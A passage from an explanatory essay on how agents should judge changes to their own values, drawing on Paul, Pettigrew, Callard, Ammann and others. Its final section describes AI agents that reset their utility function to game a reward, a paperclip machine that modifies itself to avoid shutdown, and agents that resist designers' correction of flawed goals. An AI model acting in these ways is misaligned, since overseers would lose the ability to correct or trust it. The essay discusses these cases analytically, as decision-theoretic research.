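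Steele and Stefánsson add a column headed "??" to the agent's table of possibilities to represent whatever the agent can't yet specify. One can sometimes infer how the agent values this column from their preferences. Suppose someone assigns a total probability of 0.8 to the possibilities they can name and thinks parenthood would be better by 2 in each of them, but still prefers not to have children. The named possibilities favour parenthood by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The unnamed ones have a probability of 0.2, so the person must think parenthood would be worse by more than 8 in those cases. This reveals a fear of the unknown but doesn't show whether the fear is reasonable, and Steele and Stefánsson expect that Paul would not be impressed by it.

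They therefore propose a rule for arriving at the value. The agent should ask how someone exactly like them, but more aware, would judge the outcome. If they aren't sure, they should average over the possible answers:

value now = P(v₁) × v₁ + P(v₂) × v₂ + …

Each v is a value that the more aware self might give the outcome, and P is the probability that it would. Suppose ten similar towns studied astronomy. Six came to value a telescope at 5.3, and the other four took no interest and built their roads, which are worth 3.8. Studying astronomy is then worth 0.6 × 5.3 + 0.4 × 3.8 = 4.7 to our town, and not studying is worth 3.8. The town should therefore study, though it still doesn't know what the six towns saw.

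This handles the pill better than curiosity does. Steele and Stefánsson defer only to a later self who has become more aware and hasn't changed in any way that makes them less enlightened. The sociopath has lost a concern and become aware of nothing new, so their 10 doesn't count. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that, with this restriction, the rule may rarely apply. Parents become aware of new kinds of tiredness, but they also become attached to a child, and it's hard to say whether they have discovered something that was always valuable or simply gained a new preference.

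The rule also depends on what the agent thinks being more aware means. New members of a cult usually think that longtime members see things more clearly, so by that standard the new members should defer to them.

### A committee of selves

Richard Pettigrew gives weight to the later self's values whether or not that self is wiser. He developed this view in a 2019 book, after long deliberating about whether to adopt a child, and summarises it in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021). He suggests treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decisions for now but will hand over to a successor, much as a committee changes its chair. Because its decisions affect later selves, it is obliged to consider their values. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it.

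Pettigrew first deals with not knowing what one's future values will be by treating them like any other uncertainty. If most people who emigrate come to share the values of their new country, an emigrant should think it likely that they will too. He then gives each self a weight and adds up their values. If the present self has a weight of 0.6 and the future self 0.4, a change worth −1 now and +10 later scores

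0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 10 = 3.4

so the collective should make the change. In fact the future self needs a weight of only a little over 1/11, or about 0.09, for the total to be positive.

The result therefore depends heavily on the weights, and Pettigrew admits that his argument leaves "a lot of wiggle room" in setting them. The pill also scores 3.4. Pettigrew could give the sociopath a weight close to zero, but he would need a reason. Perhaps weights should reflect how far a person identifies with a future self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which people regarded moral traits and personality as most central to who they are, which suggests that few would identify with the sociopath. But people in these studies also saw changes they didn't want as more drastic than changes they wanted. If identification sets the weights, a person's present values partly determine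 how much weight each future self gets.

Some people would give a future self's values no weight. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. He would consider it a betrayal to give the values of the rich landowner he might become a weight of 0.4. The obligation to future selves is also odd when a self will exist only if one chooses to create it. Refusing the pill that would make one a sociopath doesn't wrong the sociopath, who will never exist.

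The sum also requires the two selves to use the same scale. If one unit on the later self's scale is worth a twentieth of a unit on the present self's, the 10 becomes 0.5 and the total is −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4. Pettigrew has proposed a way to match the scales, but philosophers dispute whether anyone can make such comparisons.

Even one self's values may be difficult to measure. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, describes Pettigrew's method, which uses gambles and scores the best outcome 10 and the worst 0. If someone is indifferent between a middling outcome and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the middling outcome is worth 7.5. The method assumes that a chance matters only for what it might bring. Randell argues that risk is part of what makes some experiences valuable. Mountaineering without danger would be a different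 activity, and she thinks a teacher who could have become jaded can be proud of having stayed committed to their students. If she is right, the method will misjudge the kind of choice it was meant for. Pettigrew allows that willingness to gamble doesn't always match how much someone wants a thing, but thinks it usually does.

Paul objects that the approach treats one's future selves like other people. A person deciding whether to have a child is wondering how to live, not settling a dispute between two parties.

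### Acting on half a reason

Agnes Callard thinks such changes are often less sudden than Paul's examples suggest. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who work towards a value over months or years. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur can't yet taste what connoisseurs taste. They have what Callard calls a proleptic reason, a provisional one based on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Ammann describes the aspirant as wanting to want something before they fully know why.

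Other people can make up for what the aspirant can't yet see. A friend who loves wine can tell a beginner which bottle to try next and what to look for in it, and the beginner can rely on the friend's judgement until they have their own. Callard thinks even becoming a parent is often part of a longer process like this, because people spend years thinking about it and learning from those who have children.

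Her account explains how a person could accept a change worth −1 by their present values. A beginner may enjoy an evening with a difficult wine less than a beer, and would always choose the beer if they counted only present enjoyment. But the half-grasped value of wine is also a reason they have now, and it can outweigh the lost enjoyment. Like Paul's curiosity, it is a present value directed at values the person does not yet fully have.

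The account doesn't work for someone who has no inkling of the value. For example, people in the town that had never heard of other worlds couldn't aspire to explore them. Someone who thinks tastes are fixed might also object that the connoisseur has only found a better source of pleasure, as in the earlier case of Garry and his poetry.

Bad values are a harder case. A young banker might admire a ruthless colleague, sense something fine in never minding whom one ruins, and practise until he no longer minds. This could feel to him exactly like learning to appreciate wine, and the colleague might be an excellent teacher. Callard could reply that ruthlessness isn't a real good, so the banker never had even a partial grasp of one. That may be right, but the banker can't check it at that stage, because he would be relying on the same dim sense of value that Callard asks every aspirant to trust.

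### Small steps

Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that people can make such decisions rationally. With Sidney Morgenbesser, she distinguished choosing from picking. A shopper facing identical cans of soup picks one, because he has no reason to prefer any of them. She thought people may also have to pick their most basic values, since it would be circular to justify those values by appealing to them. In a 2006 paper, she applied this idea to "big" decisions, which transform the person who makes them and can't be taken back.

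Ruth Chang is more hopeful about cases where a person's reasons don't settle a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that the person can then create a reason by committing to one option, and so become someone for whom it is the right one. She limits this to such cases, because otherwise it isn't obvious why a person couldn't commit to a bad life as easily as to a good one. Most people's other reasons do settle whether to take the pill, so they couldn't use commitment to justify a different choice.

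Ullmann-Margalit advised being reasonable instead of trying to find the best option, for example by making the change more gradual and keeping a way back. A couple who are unsure about marriage could live together first. This advice rules out a single irreversible pill but allows most kinds of education. It is less useful for parenthood, because people can't try being parents temporarily.

The encyclopedia discusses whether each small step towards a transformation could be rational when making the whole change at once would not be. Each step could be rational, but this isn't always reassuring. In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a mass murderer. The pill also makes him more willing to take the next one.

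For example, suppose you value each unit of other people's welfare at 10 and are offered ten doses of a drug, one at a time. Each dose lowers this value by 1 and comes with a payment that is always worth 31 to you. The first dose leads you to do 1 unit of harm to others, the second 2 units, and so on up to 10. You judge each dose by the values you have just before taking it. The harm from the first dose then counts as 10 × 1 = 10, the second as 9 × 2 = 18, and the fifth and sixth as 30 each, after which the figure falls again. The harm always counts for less than the payment, so you take all ten doses. By your original values, the 55 units of harm count as 550 and the payments are worth only 310, so you would have refused the whole course.

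Being able to reverse the change doesn't solve this, because you also have to want to reverse it. After the ninth dose you could stop or take an antidote, but by then you would hardly care. To avoid the slide, you would have to see at the start that the first dose leads to the others. You could then refuse it, or take it and arrange for someone to stop you from taking a second.

### How the change came about

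Ammann judges a change in values by how it happened rather than by whether the new value is better. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, she holds that people's values can change and that some of these changes are legitimate and others are not. Because this judgement is about the process, it could apply to any kind of change she distinguishes, whether a value replaces another, adds to it or refines it.

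Ammann compares three people who all come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no view on jazz until an online recommendation system shows them video after video about it. She thinks that Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't, though both end up with the same harmless taste. The difference is how far each of them directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley is somewhere in between. Nobody coerced them, but they didn't set out to like jazz, and a company designed the system to serve its own interests.

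This standard doesn't depend on comparing old values with new ones, so it avoids the problem of weights. It also explains what is wrong with secretly giving someone the sociopath pill. But a person could read about the pill for years, talk to sociopaths, and then take it freely. Until they swallowed it, they would have directed the process as fully as Daniel did. Ammann says that self-determination is only a starting point for an account of legitimacy, and that legitimacy isn't the same as goodness. Her standard seems better suited to deciding what people may do to one another than to deciding which changes to choose for oneself.

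The power to stop is also limited when the change consists of learning a concept. Daniel could have given up on jazz after a week, but the women who met to discuss Carmita Wood's case couldn't have gone back to seeing their experiences as unrelated, even if that had been more comfortable. This doesn't make the change illegitimate, since they sought out the meeting themselves. What matters here is that they were free to decide whether to compare their experiences, though they had to decide before they knew what they would find.

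Ammann thinks it can also be wrong to prevent a legitimate change. Drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, she describes how explicit measures can narrow what people care about. A school that judges pupils by their grades directs everyone's attention to what grades measure, so people gradually stop noticing the curiosity or wisdom that grades leave out. An agent that applied Constantin's rule to a written list of its present values would run the same risk, because it would look only for things on the list and keep finding that nothing was missing. According to the workshop paper, AI systems are increasingly able to influence how people's values change, so their designers should make sure that these systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor hinder legitimate ones.

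### Agents that can rewrite their goals

Present values have a more precise role in the theory of agents that can alter their own programs. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would want to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self pursues the same one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the conditions under which this is true.

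Everitt and colleagues model an agent that alternates between acting and receiving a percept (a piece of sensory input). Each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other chooses the utility function or the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that the agent will use at the next step. The agent adds up the utility it expects at every future step, discounting later steps. They compare three ways of calculating this sum.

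Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and discovers that it can type a command to reset its utility function to 1, whatever happens on the board. To see what each kind of agent does, suppose each step counts nine-tenths as much as the one before. A constant utility of u per step then adds up to u ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10u. Suppose also that playing properly earns an average of 0.6 per step, and that a program whose utility no longer depended on its moves would play carelessly and earn 0.1 per step by the original utility function.

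| Agent | How it judges the rewrite | Rewrite | Play on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have | 10 | 6 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | By its current one, assuming it will go on acting as before | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | By its current one, foreseeing how the rewrite will change its actions | 1 | 6 | Plays on |

The hedonistic agent acts on the +10 that its future self would assign. The ignorant agent uses the right standard but doesn't foresee that the rewrite will affect its play, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent follows something close to Constantin's rule and has the foresight to resist the series of small doses.

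Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. It may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but only in ways that do not harm its original goal. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The new result covers every optimal policy, which matters more for safety because it rules out optimal policies that make harmful modifications.

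The proof assumes that the agent's percepts don't depend on how it has modified itself, which excludes other agents who can see the modification and respond to it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider a case where others can see it. A machine wants only paperclips, and its programmers are likely to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but the programmers wouldn't believe it, because once it was safe it would have no reason to keep its word.

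Suppose the machine has a 10% chance of surviving as it is and would make 100 paperclips if it survives, for an expected total of 10. If it visibly rewrites itself to care equally about its programmers, it has an 80% chance of surviving and would make 50 if it survives, for an expected total of 40. Since it now cares only about paperclips, it should make the change, even though it will then care about something else too. A merchant who cares only about profit might likewise do best to become honest, if customers can tell. Judging a change by one's present values is therefore a different policy from keeping those values, though Constantin presents them as one.

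When a realistic agent does preserve its goal, the result can be unwelcome. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the agent to learn better values by gradually altering its utility function, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. A person with bad values who followed Constantin's rule would have the same reason to avoid anything that might improve those values.

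The theorem doesn't directly cover a change in the terms in which a goal is stated. The agent has a fixed, finite set of actions and a fixed set of percepts, and its utility function assigns a number to each history of these. It never receives a percept it hadn't already given some probability. Like the agents discussed earlier whose goals concern only their own sensations, it can replace its whole theory of the world without changing its utility function.

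One could try to fit a goal about diamonds into this model by defining the utility of a history as the amount of diamond the agent infers from it using its present theory. The theory is then part of the utility function. The agent could still use better theories to predict what it will see. But replacing the theory in its goal would count as changing the goal, and a realistic agent would do this only if its later actions served the old goal equally well. An agent that began with classical atoms would keep counting diamonds by the classical theory, however much physics it learned, because keeping its values means keeping the concepts in which they are stated.

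Its designers could avoid this by including a rule for revision in the goal from the start. The agent would then want as much diamond as possible according to its best current theory, and would use de Blanc's translation, or something better, to carry the word "diamond" from one theory to the next. Adopting new terms would no longer alter its utility function. But the designers would have to choose the translation rule before anyone knew what the new theories would contain, and the agent would defend that rule as stubbornly as it would otherwise have defended the old concept of a diamond. If the rule handled carbon-14 badly, the agent would have no reason of its own to change it.
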